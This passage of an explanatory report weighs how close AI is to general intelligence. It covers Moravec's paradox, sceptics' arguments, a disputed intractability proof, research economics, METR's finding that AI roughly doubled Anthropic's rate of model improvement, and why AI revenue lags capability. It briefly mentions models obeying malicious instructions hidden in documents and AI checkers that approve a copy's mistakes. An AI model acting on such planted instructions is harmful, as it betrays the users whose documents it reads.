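Physical work is a more obvious gap. Hans Moravec wrote in 1988 that it was comparatively easy to make a computer match adults at intelligence tests or draughts, but difficult or impossible to give it a one-year-old's ability to see and move. This is now called Moravec's paradox.

Moravec attributed this to evolution. Animals have been seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, and those that did it badly tended not to survive. Abstract reasoning is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, so evolution has had little time to improve it. We call arithmetic hard because we are bad at it, even when it takes little computation. Multiplying two ten-digit numbers takes about 100 single-digit multiplications, yet most people need several minutes and a sheet of paper. By Moravec's estimate, the retina alone does vastly more computation than that every second, without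 any effort that we notice.

The evolutionary age of walking explains well why programmers struggled to write instructions for it, since we have less access to how we perform older skills. This explanation is less convincing for systems that learn from examples. Recognising objects is also an ancient skill, but computers became good at it in the 2010s, once researchers had millions of labelled photographs and fast enough chips. For such systems, the shortage of robot data may matter more than the age of the skill.

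Physical work also allows less time for reasoning and fewer failed attempts. A glass that slides off a table reaches the floor in about 0.4 seconds, so a robot that reasons for ten seconds before each action can't catch it. A language model can draft a contract 64 times and discard 63 of the drafts, but a robot's failed attempts can break things. Developers can let robots practise in simulations, although no simulation exactly matches real friction and soft materials.

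The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025) argues in a report on the future of AI that an agent can't learn how to act just by reading or watching videos, because it also needs to try things and see what they cause. In the chapter on robots, AAAI adds that nobody can yet build a robot with human-level performance across a broad range of tasks, but that there seem to be no intrinsic obstacles.

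### Does AI need a new method?

Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks the missing abilities require a different method. A language model can give every possible next token a probability because the list of tokens is fixed, but the senses provide continuous data, and nobody can list every possible next moment of a video. Suppose a ball is about to bounce either left or right. If a model has to predict a single value for each pixel, its safest answer is an average of the two outcomes, which is a faint blur on both sides. LeCun proposes that models instead predict a simplified description of the scene, ignoring details such as the exact movement of leaves, and use these predictions to plan actions.

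Some of this criticism is out of date, since newer video generators can produce a sharp video of either outcome. That doesn't show that they have learned the physics behind the bounce, and LeCun's approach may still work better for robots. His argument is weaker for office work, much of which is already text.

Gary Marcus has argued since the 1990s that neural networks often fail on cases unlike their training examples because they don't learn general rules. In one of his early demonstrations, a simple network learned to copy binary numbers from examples that were all even. Even binary numbers end in 0, so the network had never had to produce a 1 in the last place, and it copied odd numbers incorrectly. Anyone who understood the rule "copy the input" would copy them correctly. Marcus wants to combine networks with symbolic programs, which apply explicit rules to any value.

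Developers have partly taken Marcus's advice. Claude used Lean to check its proof, and Astra wrote a maze solver. Marcus can reasonably count these as symbolic tools that make up for a network's weaknesses. His opponents can reply that the network wrote the maze solver itself, so current methods were enough to produce that symbolic tool.

The survey that accompanied AAAI's report seems to support the critics. According to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, 76% of respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. More than 60% thought that a system approaching human reasoning would have to be at least half symbolic. Of the 475 participants, 67% were from academia, where few people can see the leading developers' unpublished work. The survey also predates the models of 2026.

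But the 76% figure doesn't show that most researchers think the field needs a completely new method. The question was about scaling, and the people who want to extend present methods mostly agree that scaling isn't enough. Genewein and colleagues, for example, would presumably be among the 76%, since they write that scaling up pre-training alone won't produce AGI.

The case for extending current methods is that it has worked for years. Developers have added reinforcement learning, longer reasoning, retrieval and tools to pre-training, and each addition addressed something earlier models did badly. Genewein and colleagues think further additions may produce continual learning and reliable decision-making.

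Genewein and colleagues also list problems that might require major changes, including models' tendency to make things up and to obey malicious instructions hidden in a document. A less well-known problem comes from learning to act by copying records of what other people did. Suppose doctors prescribe a strong antibiotic after seeing a lab result that their records leave out. A model that copies them will sometimes prescribe the drug without a lab result. It may then treat its own prescription as evidence that a lab confirmed the infection, because that was true whenever the drug appeared in the records. More records of the same kind won't correct this mistake, but a model can avoid it by learning from the consequences of its own actions. Genewein and colleagues say that all these problems have become less severe in newer models, and that nobody knows whether this will continue.

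Demis Hassabis agrees with the critics that important abilities are missing, yet he thinks AGI may come by 2028 or 2029. These views are compatible if researchers can fill the gaps in two or three years. How likely that is depends on whether the gaps have a common cause. Suppose there are four, and each has an 80% chance of closing by the end of 2029. If they are independent, the chance that all four close is

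0.8⁴ ≈ 0.41

If one advance would provide all the missing abilities, the chance of getting them all is 80%. Long-term memory and learning on the job probably share much of their solution, but it's harder to see why the same advance would also let a system form new scientific concepts, which Hassabis's definition of AGI seems to require.

### A proof that learning human-like cognition is intractable

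*Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) makes a stronger claim than any of these critics, that learning from data can never work. It claims to prove that building a human-like system this way is intractable, meaning that the time required grows so fast with the complexity of the situations the system must handle that no realistic computer could do it.

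They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who has perfect records of what people do in different situations and can use any learning method, including ones that nobody has invented yet. She has to find a program A, no longer than some limit, that behaves like a person slightly more often than chance:

P(A(s) is in Bₛ) ≥ |Bₛ| / |B| + ε

Here s is a situation, B is the set of all possible behaviours, Bₛ is the set of behaviours a person might show in s, and ε is a small margin. If a person might show any of 10 behaviours out of 1,000, guessing succeeds 1% of the time, and Ingenia's program has to succeed slightly more often than that.

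The proof relies on an earlier theorem about two kinds of data. A short program can predict every answer in the first kind, but no short program does noticeably better than chance on the second. Shuichi Hirahara showed in 2022 that, under standard assumptions, no fast method can always distinguish the two kinds. If Ingenia had a fast learning method, we could run it on Hirahara's data and test the resulting program on new examples. The data would be of the first kind if the program beat chance, and of the second if it didn't. This test would be a fast way to distinguish the two kinds, which contradicts Hirahara's theorem, so under the same assumptions Ingenia's method can't exist.

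*Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (Guerzhoy, 2024) shows that the proof is flawed because it runs Ingenia's method on arbitrary data, when the method only has to work on records of human behaviour. A method could be excellent at learning what people do and useless on Hirahara's data without contradiction. Human behaviour has a great deal of structure. For example, nearly every move in a record of chess games obeys the rules.

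Guerzhoy also shows that the same argument would rule out things computers can already do. If we replace human behaviour with labelled photographs, the same steps lead to the false conclusion that no computer can learn to recognise the images in ImageNet, a well-known collection, although computers have done this since 2012. The steps would even rule out learning to tell bright pictures from dark ones.

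One possible reply is that people can carry out any procedure, including encryption, so some human behaviour is impossible to learn from examples. Guerzhoy answers that people do complicated procedures on paper, and a record that includes their working may be much easier to learn from. If the record leaves out a secret key, no learner, human or machine, can predict the coded message, and an employer wouldn't expect a new employee to do so.

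Van Rooij and colleagues also argue that current systems, however impressive they look, must be wrong in exponentially many situations. Even if this is true, it may not matter much, because a system can be wrong in that many situations and still be right in most. If 300 binary digits describe a situation, there are about 2 × 10⁹⁰ possible situations, and a system that handled 99% of them correctly would still be wrong in about 2 × 10⁸⁸.

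Guerzhoy's objection defeats the proof, so there is currently no mathematical reason to think that human-level AI is out of reach. Nobody has proved that human-like behaviour is learnable either, and Guerzhoy doesn't claim that it is.

### Sceptical predictions so far

The critics have been wrong about some specific abilities and right, so far, about several others.

| Sceptical claim | Outcome by late 2026 |
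|---|---|
| LeCun, 2022: a model trained only on text will never learn that an object on a table moves when you push the table | Failed. Chatbots could answer such questions within about a year. |
| Marcus, 2022: deep learning is "hitting a wall" | Mostly failed. Models have since become far better at mathematics and programming, though they still make confident mistakes. |
| ARC Prize, before March 2026: AI will need many more actions than people to solve new games | Failed within months. |
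| Patel, 2025: models don't learn on the job as people do | Still stands. Notes help, but the weights normally stay fixed. |
| Moravec, 1988: seeing and moving like a small child is harder for machines than adult reasoning | Partly stands. Computers now recognise objects well, but general physical skill is still missing. |
| Most AAAI respondents, 2025: scaling alone won't produce AGI | Untested, because developers now do much more than scale. |

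The failed predictions were mostly about abilities that a developer can test in an afternoon. If a model can't answer a question about a table, its developer finds out at once and can check every new version. The claims that still hold mostly concern months of work or physical skills, which are slow and expensive to test. Testing whether a model improves over six months on the job takes six months, and by then its developer has usually released a newer model. These claims may still hold because current methods can't produce the abilities, or because developers have had far fewer chances to try.

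## Why can developers not simply buy faster research?

Developers can speed up research by spending more, but the gain is much smaller than the increase in cost, and no amount of money can remove some of the waiting. The leading developers already hire researchers and give them chips on an enormous scale, which allows more attempts at hard problems.

### What more effort buys

Economists treat research as a kind of production. The inputs are people, the chips on which they test their ideas, time, and the ideas that earlier researchers left behind. In simplified form,

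progress per year = c × R^λ

where R is the total research effort, c is a constant, and λ (lambda) is usually below 1 because people who work at the same time partly duplicate one another's work. If λ is 0.5, doubling the effort gives 2^0.5, or 1.41 times the progress. Twice the progress takes four times the effort, and ten times the progress takes a hundred times.

The constant c also tends to fall over time, because researchers find the easier ideas first. In 2020 the economist Nicholas Bloom and three co-authors found this in one field after another. Chipmakers, for example, needed more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s to keep doubling the number of transistors on a chip at the same pace. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives two examples from AI. Researchers have already made large gains by removing duplicated text from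 their training data and by correcting the balance between a model's size and the amount of data, and they can't make either gain again.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects estimates of how much effort AI research takes. Better methods cut the compute needed for a given result about threefold a year, while the number of researchers and the supply of chips for experiments each roughly tripled every year. So developers have had to triple their effort annually to keep their methods improving at a steady rate. If doubling research effort speeds up progress by about 40% (λ = 0.5), holding effort constant for five years would have made their methods about 14 times as efficient, instead of 243 times.

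These growth rates also give a rough idea of what a bigger budget would buy. Suppose developers permanently doubled their research effort at every future date. Progress would speed up at first, then slow again as they used up the easier ideas sooner. In the end they would be ahead by the time their effort would have taken to double anyway, which is

ln 2 / ln 3 ≈ 0.63 years

or about seven and a half months. In the formula for the best total spending on a prize of $500 billion a year, that would justify about $455 billion. A developer would therefore be right to spend a great deal, and would still have to wait.

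### Experiments and waiting

Developers use most of their research compute for experiments, meaning training that doesn't directly produce a released model. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate by Josh You of Epoch AI that only 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went into final training runs. Other researchers have estimated similar ratios for Chinese developers. An idea that helps a small model may do nothing for a large one, so researchers have to test it at several sizes, and most ideas fail.

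New researchers therefore need chips as well as desks. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, uses a model in which progress is proportional to

(research labour)^0.55 × (R&D compute)^0.45

With this formula, doubling the researchers raises progress by 46%, doubling the compute raises it by 37%, and doubling both doubles it. The formula does not account for duplicated work, and the exponents are uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues report that an attempt to measure how well researchers can substitute for experimental compute was inconclusive. If researchers are poor substitutes for compute, a developer that hires people faster than it adds chips will mostly make them wait longer to run experiments.

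Time is even harder to buy, because some experiments depend on the results of earlier ones. If each experiment takes two weeks and researchers need its result to design the next, they can run at most 26 in a year. Ten times as many chips would let them follow ten lines of work at once, but each line would still be limited to 26 experiments a year. More chips can also shorten each experiment, but only up to a point, because each adjustment to a model's parameters starts from the result of the previous one.

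This also limits how much AI can help. If AI makes a share f of a sequential process s times as fast, the whole process speeds up by

1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

Suppose a researcher spends five days writing an experiment's code and five days waiting for the result. If AI wrote the code instantly, each experiment would still take five days, so she would work only twice as fast. If AI made the coding 12 times as fast, she would work 1.85 times as fast overall, which is nearly as good.

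The formula is too pessimistic if she can work on another project while she waits, or if AI helps her choose better experiments so that she needs fewer. There is some evidence that AI can help with this choice. Anthropic compared its models with its researchers on decisions about what to do next in a project, and in April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview did better than the researchers 64% of the time, according to Cunningham and colleagues.

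Still, the limit explains why figures for individual output can look much better than a company's progress. In the second quarter of 2026, each Anthropic engineer contributed about eight times as many lines of code a day as in 2024, though Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* acknowledges that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Staff also estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive. According to Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, that claim taken literally means the model is as useful as having every technical employee do four hours of work in each hour, including meetings and thinking. Greenblatt considers this very unlikely.

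### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best evidence of how much AI speeds up a whole company comes from an assessment that METR published on 5 November 2026. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR took no payment but used free tokens from Anthropic, mostly to analyse the data.

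METR compared how fast Anthropic's scores rose before and after October 2025 on the company's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the later rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

Part of the evidence comes from unreleased Anthropic models, including three that finished training between July and October. Anthropic's own estimate, in the documentation for its model Haiku 5.5, was 1.7, and METR attributes the difference to these newer models. An outsider who looked only at released models would have had weaker evidence for any acceleration.

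The confidence interval makes the result look more certain than it is. Bot Mutiny reports that other ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that METR got only 1.4 when it included other developers' models. METR says the lower figure may arise because Anthropic's early scores were too low, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. Overall, METR judges that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3.

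METR also warns that the index may exaggerate the real improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress in the comparison period may have been unusually slow. The first warning matters most here, because the index could rise quickly without the models getting much better at office work.

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, but is very uncertain about this number. It is confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause, but thinks other factors probably contributed to the speed-up in late 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds that researchers told METR they use the models mainly as assistants, and that the models' fully independent contributions don't yet drive progress. In informal polls, staff put the gain from the latest internal model as high as 12-fold. METR treats these answers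 as very weak evidence, because staff gave them little thought and a speed-up in one person's work doesn't mean the company speeds up equally.

Anthropic said in its August risk report that AI made its research significantly faster, but that it didn't yet believe the work was going twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). METR reviewed a private version of the report and concluded that the public version understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

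Outsiders cannot properly check these conclusions, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most useful. METR writes that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were uncertain how to fit it together.

The redactions are a particular problem for METR's most surprising finding, that it saw no evidence of a major bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data that would stop further progress over the next 12 months. According to Infobae, METR has no confidence in this conclusion, and its understanding of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment. Anthropic redacted the analysis behind the conclusion, according to thezvi's blog post *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, which argues that a naive extrapolation would have AI research fully automated within a year.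 An extrapolation needs a trend, but METR has measured only two growth rates, which show that the pace changed but are too few to predict whether it will change again.

### Did AI cause the acceleration, or did more chips?

METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but compute for experiments is a separate input. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, points out that if AI made Anthropic's researchers faster, the company had a strong incentive to give them more chips for experiments. Producing twice as many ideas helps little if researchers can test only as many as before.

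In Greenblatt's formula, doubling both research labour and compute doubles progress, but labour accounts for only 55% of the increase on a logarithmic scale. Applying that 55% to METR's 80% gives 44%, which agrees with Tadepalli's conclusion that AI's own share is less than half. He says the result doesn't depend on this particular formula.

The incentive is real, but it doesn't show how many chips Anthropic actually added. It is also unclear what should count as AI's contribution. If Anthropic bought extra chips only because AI had made them more useful, AI indirectly caused that part of the acceleration too. METR's figure is closer to the right answer for estimating what would have happened without AI, while Tadepalli's is better for estimating what AI could do without more chips.

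If more capable AI researchers need a matching increase in experimental compute, the shortage of chips limits them too. Running AI agents also takes chips, which leaves fewer for the experiments the agents are supposed to speed up. In July 2026, OpenAI said that the share of its research compute used to run coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months.

### When would the acceleration sustain itself?

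Better AI speeds up research, which produces better AI. Cunningham and colleagues ask when this feedback would be strong enough to keep progress accelerating without any growth in human researchers, training compute or other outside inputs. They call this a self-sustaining acceleration. In their model it happens if

(return to research) × (effort gained per unit of ability) × (ability gained from better methods) > 1

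The return to research is about 1, because the efficiency of methods and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. Ability, measured on the Epoch Capabilities Index, rises by about 6.5 points for each 2.7-fold gain in efficiency. The remaining term, the effect of ability on research productivity, must therefore exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra point on the index must make AI research at least 15% more productive.

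They estimate that the real figure has been about 9%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers faster. Anthropic's staff later reported the fourfold gain, which is about what 9% a point compounds to over 16 points. Reaching the threshold would have required about a ninefold gain. Cunningham and colleagues think that even fourfold is very likely too high.

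Suppose a discovery makes methods 10% more efficient, which raises the index by about 0.6 points. If each point makes research 9% more productive, this raises research productivity by about 6%. That leads to a further 6% improvement in methods, then 3%, and the effect dies away. If each point made research 20% more productive, the first 10% improvement would lead to another of 12%, then 15%, and so on.

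METR's later finding that Anthropic's pace had nearly doubled seems to contradict this, but it doesn't. If each round of improvement is half as large as the one before, the total effect is

1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 2

so feedback at half the necessary strength would eventually double the pace that outside inputs produce. The 9% estimate implies feedback slightly stronger than that. A doubling is therefore roughly what the model predicts for feedback that is too weak to sustain itself. It could also be the early part of a self-sustaining acceleration, which would look much the same for the first year.

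The staff polls are a little more suggestive. The Indian Express reports that the 12-fold gain is double what staff had reported a few months earlier for Claude Mythos 5. If research productivity really doubled between those models, the gain would pass the 15% threshold as long as the newer model scored less than five points higher. But a person who works twice as fast doesn't double the company's research, and METR gives these polls very little weight. Cunningham and colleagues do expect that the return has risen, because moving from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than moving from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

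In his October paper, Tadepalli puts the chance of a self-sustaining acceleration much closer to 50%. He separates capability, the share of research tasks AI can do, from efficiency, the amount of research AI does with a given amount of compute. Both have to improve fast enough for the acceleration to sustain itself. If only efficiency improves, a developer gets more and more help with some tasks but still has to wait for people to do the rest. Capability gains alone would spread the same chips over more tasks.

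In his model, the acceleration sustains itself only if each kind of improvement has a return above 1. He estimates returns of 3.45 for capability (95% interval 0.60 to 8.22) and 1.07 for efficiency (0.45 to 2.52). The acceleration sustained itself in 49% of his simulations, but that figure is uncertain mostly because the speed of efficiency gains is poorly known. The acceleration never sustained itself in the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency gains, but it did in 85% of the fifth with the fastest. The model leaves out any shortage of experimental compute, so 49% is probably too high.

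The evidence since September therefore makes strong feedback more plausible but doesn't show that it has begun. Even if it does begin, it might not last. Cunningham and colleagues describe "growth spurts," in which AI rapidly improves one part of the process until little room for improvement remains in that part. For example, a program that already uses chips at 50% of their top speed can become at most twice as efficient.

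The acceleration might also be narrow. Cunningham and colleagues think it is more likely in tasks that are easy to check, such as improving an algorithm, than in the broad abilities most jobs require. An AI company could then make rapid progress in mathematics and software while its models still struggled to run an office. A narrow system might also discover a method of continual learning and so solve the broader problem, but nobody has measured how likely that is.

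### Do secrecy and one dominant method slow discovery?

Commercial incentives attract most of the funding for this research, but they may also make it less productive. François Chollet, who created the original ARC test, told Dwarkesh Patel in June 2024 that OpenAI had probably set back progress towards AGI by five to ten years. He thought it had caused the leading developers to stop publishing their research, and that excitement about language models had drawn people and money away from other ideas. Chollet was launching a prize for such ideas at the time, so he had an interest in the argument, but he had held similar views for years.

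Developers do keep some of their research secret. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in METR's report partly because the evidence was commercially sensitive and "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". His main concern was safety, but his argument holds only if other developers are slower because they don't know what Anthropic knows.

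It's harder to show that secrecy could delay AGI by five years. If four equally large developers were secretly doing exactly the same research, pooling their work would give them four times the useful effort and, with a λ of 0.5, double their speed. Secrecy would therefore have to halve their speed for ten years to delay AGI by five. In practice, researchers change employers and take what they know with them, and rivals can often work out a method once they know that one exists. OpenAI showed its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024 without explaining how it had trained it. Four months later, DeepSeek published a method for training a comparable model.

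Secrecy also helps a developer stay ahead of its rivals for longer, which gives investors more reason to pay for the research. Chollet's criticism leaves out this benefit.

The complaint that spending is too concentrated is stronger in principle. Suppose progress on a method is the square root of the money spent on it, in billions of dollars. A field that spends $100 billion on one method gets 10 units of progress. Moving $1 billion to a second method would lose about 0.05 units on the first and gain 1 unit if the second were equally good. The move is therefore worth making even if the second method has only a 6% chance of being equally good. But a company that already sells products based on the first method may decide against the move, because its customers want a better model soon.

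Research on other methods can lose much of its share of funding without losing any money. If total funding rises tenfold and its share falls from 20% to 2%, it receives the same amount as before. That amount may buy less, because the boom has also raised chip prices and researchers' salaries. But some investors will pay for research with no product in sight. By 2025, Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, had raised about $3 billion for a company that had no product to sell.

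Events since 2024 have also weakened Chollet's case. Six months after he made the charge, OpenAI's o3 model did very well on his original ARC test, which earlier language models had mostly failed, and he called the result an important advance. OpenAI built o3 by adding reinforcement learning and long reasoning to a language model, so the dominant method had more room to develop than he had thought. Focusing on that method would still have delayed progress if a neglected one could have produced continual learning by now. This can't be tested, but a delay of several months from secrecy is much more plausible than one of five to ten years.

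## Why does income from AI lag behind what the systems can do?

Customers paid Anthropic and OpenAI about $27 billion in the third quarter of 2026, an annual rate of roughly $108 billion. That is about 0.2% of the $50 trillion a year that employers worldwide spend on labour, which seems low given that the models can help prove the Riemann hypothesis. Either businesses are slow to use what developers have already built, or the systems still can't do most of the work that employers pay for.

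### What developers earn

Anthropic's figures are more reliable because it had to publish a prospectus before selling shares. US rules require an audit of the annual figures in a prospectus, but figures for part of a year are usually unaudited. Revenue rose from $41 million in 2023 to $386 million in 2024 and $4.6 billion in 2025, then reached $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses*. An amended prospectus gave third-quarter revenue as $16.96 billion, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026).

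OpenAI is private, so most of its figures come from leaks. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* cites 2025 revenue of $13.07 billion from an audited statement that the journalist Ed Zitron made public and the Financial Times verified. The only figure for the third quarter of 2026 is $10 billion, which The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* attributes to an unnamed person. The two companies have also counted revenue differently in the past, so their total is approximate.

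Press reports often quote a "run rate" instead, an informal measure that extends the revenue of a quarter, a month or even a day to a full year (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut*). In late September, *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (Mills, 2026) cited unnamed sources for a figure of nearly $70 billion. *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue*, a Wall Street Journal report republished by Hindustan Times, cited other unnamed sources for a figure of $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier and nearly 20% below OpenAI's internal outlook. The two reports differ by about $20 billion for late September. The lower figure fits the quarterly revenue much better. If sales grew steadily by 50% a quarter and totaled $10 billion for the quarter, September's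 share was about $3.8 billion, or $46 billion a year.

Revenue also understates how much work AI does, because customers may pay far less for it than they would have paid in wages. If AI costs a tenth of the human wage, $108 billion of revenue represents about $1.1 trillion of replaced labour, or 2% of the world's total. At a fiftieth, it represents 11%. But a change that large would be hard to miss in statistics on jobs or output, and Alex Imas, who directs research on the economics of AGI at Google DeepMind, describes the broader economy as "almost remarkably unchanged".

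The lag could be short. Anthropic's revenue grew 47% between the second and third quarters, and at that pace it would reach $500 billion a year in a little over five more quarters. However, that pace may not continue, since growth had already slowed from more than 140% the quarter before, and OpenAI's revenue has reportedly plateaued.

For now, many companies use AI but few spend much on it. Over 12 months, Anthropic earned at least $100,000 from each of more than half of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus*. One office worker costs roughly $100,000, and these companies typically employ thousands of people. Anthropic's five largest customers accounted for about a quarter of its revenue.

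### Weak links

A weak link is a task that stays slow, or that people must still do, and so limits the output of a whole process. For example, a researcher whose code is written instantly still has to wait for her experiments. Suppose an insurance claim takes nine hours of reading documents, calculating the payment and writing letters, plus one hour of inspecting the damaged house. If AI does the paperwork instantly, an hour of human work settles ten times as many claims as before, but it can't settle more than that unless inspections also get faster.

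Now suppose the insurer doesn't trust the paperwork, and an employee spends two hours checking it. Each claim then takes three hours instead of ten, and the gain is only

1 / (0.1 + 0.2) ≈ 3.3

Halving the time spent on the check would raise the gain to fivefold, but a model that wrote the letters twice as fast would not increase it. The insurer also won't get 3.3 times as much business, because the number of house fires stays the same. It saves money only if it cuts staff or finds them other useful work.

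Something similar seems to be happening in software. The economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but releases by only 30%, without a corresponding rise in downloads, as MIT Sloan reported in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026). If programmers wrote code 2.8 times as fast while everything else took as long as before, a 30% rise in releases would mean that writing code had been about 36% of the work. That is believable, since people also have to decide what to build, review the code and fix what breaks. But coding activity is a poor measure of speed, because a model can easily produce more code than the job needs.

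The missing downloads are more worrying for anyone who hopes to make money from this code. Users have limited time, so new programs must compete with old ones for it. Some of the extra releases may also be programs nobody needed.

Weak links may also explain why a large company can gain little when AI makes some of its teams much more productive. In One Useful Thing's *The Organizational AI Gap*, Ethan Mollick, a management professor, says executives keep telling him about teams of two or three people who have become ten to a hundred times more productive with AI. These teams finish projects that used to take dozens of people months, but their companies don't become much more productive, and the teams get into conflicts with legal, marketing and sales. These are executives' stories, not measurements, and a manager may well remember the best team and forget the others. Still, finishing a product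 in a week helps little if the lawyers take three months to approve it.

### The cost of reorganising

Businesses were also slow to adopt electricity. Edison opened his first power stations in 1882, but electric motors still provided less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899, according to Paul David's *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). Their share took about two more decades to reach half.

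A company that gives every employee a chatbot and changes nothing else may be repeating a mistake that many factory owners made when they switched from steam to electricity. In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned long shafts under the ceiling, and belts connected the shafts to the machines. Many owners first replaced the engine with a large electric motor and kept the shafts and belts, which saved little. The big gains came from giving each machine its own motor, which let owners arrange machines in the order of the work and use lighter, single-storey buildings. That meant rebuilding the factory, which made little sense while the old one still worked.

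Reorganising can make a business look less productive at first. A firm whose 100 employees produce $10 million worth of services a year might have ten of them stop serving customers for two years to clean up old records, rewrite procedures and work out which tasks to give to AI. Measured output per employee would fall by 10%, although the firm would be building something valuable. If the new procedures then raised output to $13 million, productivity would end up 30% higher than before the reorganisation. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021) call this dip and later rise the productivity J-curve. They estimated that counting this sort of hidden investment in computers and software would have made measured American productivity about 16% higher at the end of 2017.

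The J-curve can be used to excuse almost any disappointing result, since a failing technology and one at the bottom of the J look the same for a while. A better test is whether firms that had already made the hidden investments benefit sooner. El Español's *El gigante y el solitario* (2026) describes a study of 2,596 American companies by Srinivasan, Chen and Chintha. Among firms whose staff did work that generative AI could affect, leading companies' shares outperformed their competitors' by 19 percentage points in the first year after ChatGPT's release and by 39 points after two. The advantage was concentrated in firms that had already built up research, operating knowledge or data expertise, and disappeared in those that hadn't. The J-curve predicts this, but share prices reflect investors' expectations, so the study doesn't show that these firms had become more productive.

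Some companies have begun to reorganise. Infobae's *Todos seremos jefes de agentes de IA* (2026) reports that Microsoft offered voluntary departures to 60,000 employees, a quarter of its staff. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, said he wanted those who stayed to direct AI agents and wasn't trying to replace jobs one by one.

Surveys suggest that AI use is spreading faster than profit from it. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, 40% of companies with more than $1 billion in revenue said they were scaling up agents, up from 27% a year earlier. The share of companies reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%. The Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis reported in August that the share of American firms using AI, as measured by the same Census Bureau question, had risen from 18% to 22% in eight months. At that pace, half of firms would use AI in less than five years, several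 times faster than factories adopted electric motors.

The Census figure also gives a rough idea of how much AI revenue is missing because firms haven't started using AI. If the 22% of firms that use AI produced all of the $108 billion and the rest began spending at the same rate, revenue would rise to about $490 billion, still only 1% of the labour bill. Even that estimate is too high, because large firms tend to adopt first and part of the revenue comes from consumers. Most of the gap must therefore come from how little existing users delegate to AI.

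### The cost of checking

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) argues that users delegate so little to AI because they can't check more of its work. In the paper's account, the cost of automating a task falls as compute gets cheaper, but the cost of verifying the result depends on human time and on how long mistakes take to show. The paper points out that the first AI products to spread widely were chat, images and short pieces of code, all of which a person can judge in seconds.

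Using a second AI to do the checking may not help much. Suppose a model makes a serious mistake in 10% of its reports. If an independent checker misses 10% of those mistakes, only 1% of all reports go out with a serious mistake. But if the checker is a copy of the model and misunderstands the same things, it could approve nearly all of the bad reports. Catalini and colleagues warn that such checking creates false confidence.

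Their theory doesn't necessarily predict low income, though. They expect competition to push firms into using AI without proper checks, because the firm keeps the savings while other people bear much of the risk. Developers would then earn a great deal from work that only looks useful. If the cost of checking explains low revenue, most firms must still be unwilling to use AI without those checks.

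Employers don't check everything people do. If checking an invoice costs $3 and a missed mistake costs $200 on average, the check is worth doing only when more than 1.5% of invoices contain mistakes. A firm would therefore check an AI agent that gets 3% of invoices wrong, but not one that gets 1% wrong. Because a modest improvement in reliability can remove the whole cost of checking, income could rise abruptly after a long period in which better models seemed to make little difference. Firms bear this cost partly because the systems are unreliable, so it would fall if the systems worked as well as a good employee.

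### How well agents work together

Another explanation, from Imas, Koh and Legg's *The Economics of Intelligence* (2026), is that tests usually compare one AI agent with one person, while in the market organisations compete with organisations. They think the economy will change dramatically only when agents get good at coordination, which means dividing up work, handing it over without losing information and catching one another's mistakes.

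In one experiment, 100 people took tests in six subjects, including mathematics, science and economics. A person's score in one subject did little to predict their scores in the others. Infobae reports that pairs with complementary strengths did 32% better than random pairs. Companies benefit from this when they pair a good engineer with a good salesperson. Copies of one model have the same strengths and weaknesses, so adding another copy gets more work done but may not correct the first one's mistakes.

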